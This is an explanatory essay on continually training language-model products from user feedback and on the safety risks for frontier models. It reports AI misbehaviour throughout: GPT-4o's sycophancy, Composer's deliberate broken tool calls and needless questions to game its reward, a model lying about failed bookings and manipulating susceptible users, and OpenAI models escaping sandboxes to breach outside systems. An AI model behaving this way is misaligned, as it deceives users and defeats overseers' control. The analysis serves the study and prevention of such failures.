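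## Language-model products trained on what their users do

ChatGPT became sycophantic in April 2025 without any attacker planting votes. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind it, in just under a year. After the latest one, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a short explanation within days, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer one on 2 May.

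### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its updates with reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals for things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. OpenAI believes that votes sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

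Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose the old mix of signals scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, and two separate changes each add 0.12 to the flattering answer's score. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores 0.08 higher, so both changes would pass if tested separately. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and didn't publish how it weighted the signals, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the votes.

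The update passed most of its checks. Offline tests generally looked good, but none measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while. In the A/B test, the small group of users who got the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which the new training had also used as a reward signal. An A/B test is weak protection when it measures the same thing the model was just trained to increase.

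The only warning came from the experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model before release. Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose the positive numbers over their impressions and released the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Noticing the problem took longer than undoing it, as was probably true at Tencent.

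OpenAI then changed its release rules. Concerns about behaviour, such as deception or an unpleasant personality, can now block a release even when the A/B test looks good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even small updates. It didn't say how strong a tester's unease has to be to stop a release. If every update seems slightly off to somebody, OpenAI will also have to decide whose unease counts.

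### Hearts at Meta

An experiment at Meta measured a similar trade-off. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on the hearts that people can add to its replies. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the engineers trained a reward model to predict which replies would. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using the same rewards for helpfulness and safety and changing only the weight on hearts.

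| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model learned to say goodbye from training on hearts, because people tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

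Meta had chosen hearts because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. But people who already like a chatbot will give hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that getting more hearts makes users return. A model that cuts conversations short could make them less likely to return.

The A/B test gave each version about a million prompts, which produced roughly 1,000 hearts for the baseline and 1,097 for the middle version. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. The true uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

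The reward model had predicted changes in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot with a correlation of 0.95. Han and colleagues suggest using it to stop bad releases, but those ten versions had not trained on its scores. Once a model has trained on them, a high score may just mean that the model says goodbye more often.

### Cursor Tab and the value of showing nothing

Meta's experiment was a single round of training, but Anysphere trains the Tab model in its code editor, Cursor, in a continuous loop. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

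In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion is worth on average

0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted is worth 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15. The model does best by showing only suggestions with a chance above 25%. GitHub's Copilot, a rival product, had used a separate small model to hide unpromising suggestions, according to an outside analysis that Jain cites. Cursor instead wanted its main model to stop producing them.

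Cursor's training method makes each choice more or less likely in proportion to its reward. The formula is correct only for choices made by the current model, and after one update the logged choices come from an older one. An ad company might reweight the old log by inverse propensities. Cursor instead releases the new checkpoint and collects fresh responses, which took one and a half to two hours per step in September 2025. Like a recommender, the system still needs some exploration.

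Cursor says the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and users would accept about 303. Programmers would then get about the same amount of help and reject about 30% fewer suggestions.

Acceptance rate can mislead when it is the only target. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. An early version trained with reinforcement learning instead padded its code with comments, until the engineers added a penalty for them.

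### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's larger model, an agent that reads and edits files, runs commands and searches the web. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its main reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe an additional stage that trains on real sessions. Their reason is that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, gave another reason on Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He said the model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulation, and then tries tricks that it doesn't use with real users.

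Each round of the loop has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint and converts users' responses into rewards.
2. The training program calculates a change to all of the model's weights.
3. The new checkpoint takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, to make sure it hasn't got significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases it.

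This takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. At ByteDance, only the embedding tables changed faster than that, while the weights that all users shared changed once a day. Composer 2 starts from an open model with about a trillion weights, so size alone evidently doesn't rule out frequent updates. But the rewards are noisy, and each update needs a large batch of sessions to make progress.

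CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers. The median task requires changes to 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests, and its description is only 390 characters long. That makes CursorBench a more realistic test of vague requests. Cursor regularly updates the set with harder tasks, but the benchmark could still miss declines in a model's performance on work that Cursor's engineers don't do.

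Cursor also reports an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor does not give confidence intervals, sample sizes or the length of the test. The figures are plausible compared with the gains of 1.9% to 2.1% that Kuaishou reported for its ads, but nobody outside Cursor can check them.

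### Two loopholes in the reward

When Composer wants to read a file or run a command, it writes a tool call, a line in a fixed format that the editor carries out. Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer learned to write broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

Cursor hasn't published its rewards, but simple numbers show why this paid off. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. If a task has a 30% chance of success, trying it is worth

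0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · (−1) = −0.4

A discarded example has no effect on training, as if its reward were 0, so a broken call has a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. The model can learn to make broken calls without planning to. If it makes them by accident in 2 of 100 attempts at hard tasks, training makes the other 98 less likely and has no direct effect on those 2. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so broken calls become more common. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, with a reward of −1, which makes a real attempt better even when its chance of success is tiny.

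The other loophole involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Cursor couldn't simply penalize questions, because asking is sometimes the right thing to do, as when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits was falling sharply. Tab's zero reward for showing nothing is useful because the programmer didn't ask for a suggestion, whereas a Composer user has asked for work.

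The share of edits that survive, a common quality measure, can rise while this happens. Suppose users make 80 easy requests, where 90% of edits survive, and 20 hard ones, where 40% do. If Composer attempts them all, 80% of its edits survive. If it answers the hard requests with questions instead, 90% survive, but users get eight fewer useful edits. Nothing indicates that this explains the A/B results for Composer 1.5, but a higher survival rate alone couldn't rule it out.

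Cursor noticed the fall by monitoring the share of responses with edits, and then changed the reward until the share stabilised. Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one could easily have missed the problem, because Cursor can release over 30 checkpoints a week and small losses add up.

### Whether users expose the cheating

Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users, because every part of the system that turns behaviour into a reward can have a loophole. But they argue that it is also harder to hide from real users. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but people who want their work done will object, so developers can treat each hack as a bug report.

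Cursor's examples support this only partly. Users presumably disliked the failed tasks and needless questions, but their reactions didn't affect the reward, because the program discarded examples with broken calls and didn't penalize asking questions. Engineers noticed the excess questions through monitoring. They also find hacks in simulations. While training Composer 2, they saw the model put long chains of reasoning into code comments, and they added a reward to discourage this. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that had to rebuild a deleted feature and found the missing function's signature in a leftover cache file. Automated monitoring tools helped Cursor find such cases.

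The argument also assumes that a cheated user will be unhappy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a cheated user is content. The researchers started with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, an open model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers retrained it on those ratings over several rounds.

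In one setting, the model had to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had worked. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying but began talking users out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

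In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as drug use, and only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. Suppose each user gives a thumbs-up to 60% of replies, and the manipulation raises this to 90% among the susceptible 2%. Those users would be the most pleased with the model, and an A/B test would show a slight improvement in the overall rate, from 60% to 60.6%.

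Standard safety tests were little better at detecting the harmful behaviour. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on tests for flattery and toxicity. When Williams and colleagues used safety examples for up to three quarters of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly but the test scores improved, which could have given a developer false confidence.

The simulation made some of this easy by describing susceptible users as gullible or implying that they were, though the effect survived when the researchers removed that hint. The researchers also acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic, and all of their users were simulated.

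Data from real users shows the same pattern, more mildly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it.

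People who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Severe risk of distorted beliefs was also rare, appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate test on artificial prompts, Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each and selected the one that an Anthropic reward model scored highest. This did not much change how common harmful answers were. A reward model trained on broader goals may therefore avoid amplifying what raw votes favour, though it did not remove the problem. This fits OpenAI's account of a primary signal that limited flattery.

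Cursor's claim is probably right about failures that users can see and dislike before the company computes the reward. Such failures are easier to catch in programming, because code that doesn't run annoys people quickly and Cursor can check later whether an edit survived. But a user may be happy for months with code that has a security hole, or with a false report that all tests passed.

### Other products and what outsiders can verify

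Other companies use feedback from users more slowly. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Cognition built with Applied Compute to find bugs in new code. Cognition's staff tried early versions, and the engineers recorded how long they waited before switching to something else. The engineers then penalized each answer by the share of testers who would have left before it arrived. If 30% had left after 20 seconds, a 20-second answer lost 0.3 points. Training with this penalty from the start produced a fast model that missed real bugs, so the engineers first trained for accuracy alone and added the penalty afterwards.

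This feedback came from employees and arrived between training runs, so it is closer to ordinary product testing than to Cursor's loop. The model caught up with Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, on tasks like those in its training. On bugs from Cognition's own code, which it had never trained on, its gap to Opus narrowed from 0.49 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Start-ups now sell continual training as a service. Inc. Russia reports that one of them, Trajectory, has 18 employees and raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million. A customer picks an open model and connects Trajectory's platform to its own applications. The platform then retrains the model automatically, using data from those applications on how well the model does. Harvey uses the platform for analysing contracts and Rogo uses it for valuing businesses. Trajectory's founders stress that people remain in control of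 the training. The article lists Tinker, Prime Intellect and Applied Compute as competitors. It contains no measurements of whether customers' models improve, and the funding, which reflects investors' expectations, is weak evidence that they do.

The largest laboratories have said less about training on what their users do. OpenAI confirms that it trains on users' votes, and said after the GPT-4o episode that it would weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily, but it describes separate releases weeks or months apart. Cursor is training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, using ten times the computing power, and hasn't said whether it will update that model every few hours.

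Nearly all the evidence for these loops comes from the companies that sell the products. Composer 2's scores on public tests don't isolate the effect of training on real use, because they measure the whole model, and most of its training was simulated. A convincing test would give some users a frozen checkpoint and others the continually trained model for several months, and have outsiders judge the finished code.

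### When the tasks get longer

Cursor's loop works partly because programmers react quickly. Most sessions are short, and Composer gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours and get less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a finished result. A programmer who reviews an edit every five minutes gives 60 responses in five hours, compared with one response from a programmer who assigns a single five-hour task.

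The responses also come too late for the current loop. With a new checkpoint every five hours, an eight-hour task ends after Cursor has replaced the model that started it. Cursor must either train on an older model's choices, which its method is meant to avoid, or release checkpoints less often. Ad companies face the same choice between waiting for purchases and training on incomplete data, but they can count millions of clicks in the meantime.

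A single reward for a long task also gives little information about which step went wrong. Composer's sessions can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If one bad tool call among several hundred lowers the chance of success from 60% to 59%, then by the formula for A/B tests, detecting the difference reliably would take about 38,000 sessions with the mistake and as many without it.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore gives feedback at the point of the mistake. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a reminder of the available tools just before that step and calculates the model's output probabilities with the reminder present. It then trains the model to move towards those probabilities without the reminder, for that step only. One session is enough to produce a useful correction. But the reminder reflects Cursor's view of good behaviour, and the user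 may never have noticed the mistake. If longer tasks make companies rely more on such hints, their models will learn less from what users do.

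## Which lessons carry over to frontier models

Cursor's loop is the closest anyone has come to retraining a large language model as often as ad companies retrain their models. Frontier models, the most capable general models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are still released as fixed versions. Ding and colleagues at Meta compared the length of training runs for recommenders and language models, and Liu and colleagues at ByteDance compared how fast tastes and language change. Neither comparison covers the damage an update can do, which depends on how well people can judge the output, how much of it a test can cover, who shares the weights, what the model can do while it learns, and which abilities it gains.

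### Judging open-ended work

An ad company's model predicts whether a user will click, and the company finds out within minutes. But if a language model drafts a flawed will, the flaw may come to light only when a relative contests the will, perhaps twenty years later. The client may give the draft a thumbs-up at once, but that measures how it looked to someone who probably isn't a lawyer.

Imperfect judges also slow down learning. Suppose model A gives a better answer than model B in a share *q* of cases, and judges recognise the better answer with probability *a*. Model A then gets this share of the votes:

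share = ½ + (2a − 1) · (q − ½)

If *q* is 60% and the judges are always right, A gets 60% of the votes. If they are right only 60% of the time, A gets 52%. Its lead is a fifth as large, so the company needs about 25 times as many votes to detect it. If the judges are right 90% of the time, the company needs only about 1.6 times as many votes as it would with judges who are always right.

This calculation assumes that the judges' mistakes favour neither model. If judges like flattery, more votes only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI thinks this is part of what happened with GPT-4o.

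Clicks arrive quickly, but fraud teams wait weeks for disputes, and Zillow waited months for resales. In both cases, mistakes accumulated before the outcomes arrived. Those systems are a better guide than click prediction to a model that gives legal or business advice. But some of a language model's work gets a better label than a click. A program can run the tests for a piece of code or verify a formal proof in seconds, without involving a user. Even so, code with a security hole can pass every test if none of them checks for it.

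### What a release test can cover

An ad model outputs one number between 0 and 1, so engineers can compare a retrained model with the old one on millions of recorded ad showings, country by country, and find most of what has changed. A language model writes text and, as an agent, runs commands, so nobody can list everything that might have changed.

A clean test result also doesn't rule out a low rate of bad replies. If a company tests *n* replies and finds nothing wrong, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. With 3,000 clean replies, that upper limit is 0.1%, or 10,000 bad replies a day for a service that sends 10 million. The limit applies only to the kinds of request in the test.

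General behaviour can change between model versions, as it did with one of OpenAI's newer models. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of their sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. OpenAI built the newer model to work on an objective for a long time, and found that it often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. It did this, for example, in an internal evaluation on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Users want a model that does long tasks to be persistent, and anyone writing tests for the earlier models would have had little reason to check for the side effects of persistence.

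These were separate releases with a lot of training between them, and a five-hour update changes much less. A company could also limit the change by comparing the probabilities that the old and new checkpoints give to the same replies. It could then hold back any update that shifts them too far on average. But a backdoor that one prompt in a million triggers might barely affect the average, and small shifts can add up over many updates.

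*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, proposes safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI, because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes an equally rigorous argument hard to write.

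### How far adapters and experts keep an update local

A language model has nothing like a recommender's table rows, so engineers who want to limit an update to some users need another way to separate them. The most obvious choice is an adapter, the set of small matrices that Yoo and colleagues trained alongside a frozen model. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has two 4,096 by 8 matrices with 65,536 weights in total, about 0.4% of the full matrix's 16.8 million.

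A company could keep one adapter per customer, load it only for that customer's requests, and delete it if the customer's data turned out to be corrupt. A troll could then spoil only his own adapter. But the adapter affects every reply that customer gets, so training it on contracts might also change how the model writes emails or responds to a dangerous request. Separate adapters also prevent the company from pooling data, so if a thousand customers each run into the same fault once, no adapter gets enough evidence to correct it, whereas Cursor can combine their sessions. One adapter trained on everybody's data would solve that, but a bad update would again reach everybody. That update would still be easier to remove than a change to the full weights.

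A mixture of experts does less to keep updates local. In this design, some of a model's layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Training on a token changes the experts that processed it, along with the router and the layers that every token uses. Suppose a layer has 256 experts and the router picks 8 at random for each token. A reply of 100 tokens would miss any particular expert with a probability of

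(1 − 8/256)^100 = 4%

so one short reply would change about 96% of the experts in that layer. Real routers don't choose at random, and a single reply probably reaches fewer. A batch of thousands of sessions will still reach nearly all of them. The design saves computation, and it does nothing to keep one user's data away from another user's replies unless engineers reserve particular experts for particular customers, which would work much like adapters.

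Combining the two speeds that ByteDance uses seems the most practical option. A company could update customers' adapters every day and the shared weights only after thorough tests.

### A model that acts while it learns

Exploration can do more harm in an agent, which can run commands on a real computer, than in a recommender, which may show somebody a video they don't like. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the models obtained test solutions, and OpenAI says they were pursuing the benchmark goal.

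The July incident was in an evaluation, but a similar one occurred in training two months later. In July, OpenAI used sandboxes for certain training and evaluation data and switched off internet access only for some tasks. Afterwards it cut more connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. On 20 September, a model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused frontier training and had its own models attack the environment, and they found vulnerabilities in almost all of the remaining services. Training resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's announcement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces.

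OpenAI described its new policy on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company has removed live internet access for all frontier models during training. Agents in training still use browsers, computer tools and coding environments, but these connect to an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages. The agents may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised.

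The policy applies to the environments where OpenAI trains and evaluates frontier models, not to customers' use of released ones. OpenAI considers live internet access unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, so some tests might still use it. The policy will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would be. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) restated the policy on 18 November.

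IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the internet is useful for teaching browsing, but says it lets a capable, misaligned agent affect systems beyond the company's control. Anthropic has also begun restricting access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who doubts that complete isolation is worth its cost. He was discussing data centres with no physical connection to the internet, which would need research teams on site around the world. His objection applies only partly to OpenAI, which relies on virtual machines and network barriers instead.

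This policy is hard to apply to continual training. OpenAI distinguishes models in development, which may not have completed their safety training, from released models, but a continually trained model is both. Composer works in users' editors, and Cursor then trains on records of those sessions. Although the training program needs no internet connection, the model learns from actions taken on real computers. OpenAI could probably train this way without breaking its rule, because a released checkpoint would take those actions. But the company also requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and releasing a new checkpoint every five hours would leave very little time for one.

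### Updates that add abilities

A better ad model only predicts clicks more accurately, but a better general model may also write better malware. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys such a system. "Critical" capability could create new routes, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

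A model that keeps learning could cross a threshold between tests. Suppose it solves 40% of a set of hard hacking tasks, the threshold is 50%, and each weekly update trained on coding sessions adds half a percentage point. No single update would look alarming, but the model would reach the threshold after 20 weeks. If the company ran its full hacking tests every 13 weeks, it would find out in week 26.

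Nobody has shown that updates from user feedback add dangerous skills at anything like this rate. Cursor reported small gains, and the problems with the GPT-4o update were mainly in how the model treated people. Still, coding sessions train skills that hackers also need, and the harm from those skills would be harder to undo than a drop in recommendations. A rollback removes the ability from new conversations, but it can't reverse a break-in already carried out with the model's help.

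### Constant updates, frequent releases or frozen weights

Richard Sutton, who helped to pioneer reinforcement learning, thinks it is a mistake to freeze models after training. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an episode of Sequoia Capital's podcast, he says that before the current AI boom nobody would have needed the phrase "continual learning", because all learning is continual. He and Javed, his former student, founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience rather than from people. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so any model of it is an approximation that has to keep changing, and training on synthetic data is "a big mistake".

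Ad models and recommenders support the premise, since they lose accuracy when companies stop updating them. The conclusion has less support, because Netflix's homepage and most of the retail forecasting methods adapt to much of what is new through their inputs, without changing their weights. OpenAI's offline world also goes directly against the advice about simulators, and it has the drawback Sutton and Javed point to, because a saved web page can't respond in every way a live site would.

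Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop. This method, which resets little-used units, comes from the 2024 study of plasticity that he co-wrote. That study showed that networks can keep their ability to learn new things, but forgetting is the loss of old ones. At Kuaishou, penalising changes to important weights hardly reduced forgetting, and replaying old data helped only a little. Sutton, who has a company to promote, may be right that a cure exists, but the published experiments don't establish it.

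Others could reasonably argue that frequent releases are enough. In Fast Company, Sullivan (2026) counted the days between flagship releases from the two largest laboratories.

| Company | First half of 2026 | Second half, up to late September | Releases in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | one every 46 days | one every 26 days | 8 |
| OpenAI | one every 46 days | one every 51 days | 6 |

OpenAI slowed slightly according to the figures, although Sullivan describes both companies as speeding up. Many of the releases were cheaper or more specialised versions of an earlier flagship, and the time between completely new flagships changed little during the year.

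With a release every 26 days, users get weights that are on average 13 days past their release, plus the time the company spent on training and testing. That delay would be unacceptable for an ad model, but it may be fine for a language model that can look up this week's news on the web. Under the square-root rule for the best retraining interval, the drop from 46 days to 26 would be expected if the cost of a release fell by two thirds and the cost of staleness stayed the same. But companies don't choose release dates only for accuracy. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at Gartner, told Sullivan that laboratories also time releases to protect market share, win business customers and shape investors' expectations.

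Companies that release new versions frequently also use data from their users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information from users, human trainers and researchers as one of three sources of data, and includes improvement after deployment among the stages of development. So the disagreement is mostly about speed and whether the company tests a finished version before anybody uses it.

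The safety argument against constant updates is that an evaluation covers one set of weights, so once the weights change, the results describe a model that users no longer have. OpenAI's guidelines reflect similar reasoning in calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Published disclosures have the same problem. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the EU's AI Act, says that its training-data figures apply to the model and all its later releases. If OpenAI trained Astra every night on that day's conversations, those figures would soon be out of date.

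However, a model's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. New instructions from xAI changed Grok's behaviour overnight, apparently with the same weights. A company that never updates its model also leaves known faults in place, as happens with a spam filter that nobody retrains. The safety argument for freezing weights is strongest for a model near a dangerous threshold and much weaker for one that suggests the next line of code.

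### Predictions that could fail

If the industrial record is a good guide, it should support predictions specific enough to be wrong.

| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Narrow products with quick feedback get continual training first | General assistants update daily from their users while most coding and search tools stay frozen |
| Full retrains persist | A leading company improves one set of weights for three years without starting afresh |
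| Checking, and not training, limits the pace | Companies run their full tests on every update and still release daily |
| Models exploit proxy rewards | Outside audits of several products find that rewards rose only when the work improved |
| Organised users attack early | Several products train on their users for two years, and audits find no coordinated campaign |

Cursor fits the prediction about narrow products, since programmers react quickly to its suggestions. But its loop was already running when the prediction was made, so it doesn't count as a successful forecast. The next few products will be a better test. Trajectory's customers fit only partly, because contract analysis and business valuation are narrow but the outcomes come late. Cursor's own fit is also imperfect, because its Composer model can write almost any kind of program and so is not very narrow.

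The evidence that full retrains persist is good so far. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) makes the same statement about Astra's predecessor. These are answers on a regulatory form, and they don't show how much a new model learned from an older one's output. Companies also need a full retrain whenever they change the architecture, as recommender teams do. There is also evidence against persistence. Warm starts gave good results on Microsoft's ad model, and Composer gets its updates without a fresh start, although someone first had to train the open model it is built on. Sutton and Javed are betting that full retrains won't persist.

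Whether checking limits the pace depends on the company. OpenAI wrote in November that its safety requirements slow its releases, and that it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The pause after the September escape stopped frontier reinforcement learning for 11 days. Earlier, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from higher security standards. The UK's AI Security Institute, an outside tester, also paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after agents with internet access acted against real people beyond the scope of their task. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says most evaluation work could resume around 1 October, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of each run.

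Much of this delay came from securing the places where models train, rather than from checking finished updates. Anthropic nearly doubled its rate of releases in the same months, which would be unlikely if checking were a general limit. Cursor fits its tests into a five-hour round, and the need for a large batch of sessions seems to limit its pace at least as much as testing does. Tencent's Ekko skipped validation, so the question doesn't arise there. The number of days each version spends in training and in testing would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish it.

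Running tests in parallel would allow more releases but not fresher ones. If a full set of tests takes 14 days, a company could start testing a new version and release a tested one every day, but each release would be at least 14 days old when users got it. If a test found a serious fault, the company would also have to discard any later versions that had inherited it, up to two weeks' worth.

The safest of these predictions is that models will exploit their rewards. Composer's broken tool calls and the goodbyes of Meta's chatbot came from training on users' reactions. The 2026 incidents suggest that similar problems occur without user feedback. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three break-ins by the company's own models partly to "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Those models were taking tests and not earning rewards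 at the time, so the incidents are only indirect evidence of what continual training would do. Some model will almost certainly find some loophole, so the more important question is how long a loophole lasts in a product that updates every few hours. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the flattery in GPT-4o, and at Cursor's pace about 14 more checkpoints could have come out in that time.

The prediction about organised attacks has the weakest support. Users coordinated an attack on Tay within hours of its launch, but there is no proof that they changed its weights. Spammers have sent Gmail huge numbers of false reports. Experiments show that votes can make a small model prefer insecure code, but nobody has publicly documented a group of users changing a frontier model through feedback.

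The motive to manipulate feedback may also be weaker than it was for spammers. People who pay for a coding tool mostly want it to work, and voting for bad code would make it worse for them too. But a company that sells a software library would gain a lot if coding agents recommended its library first, and a few thousand accounts that accept those suggestions and reject others would look like satisfied customers. The lack of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that none have happened. Companies that train on feedback could improve the evidence by publishing how many coordinated campaigns they find, as Google did for Gmail.
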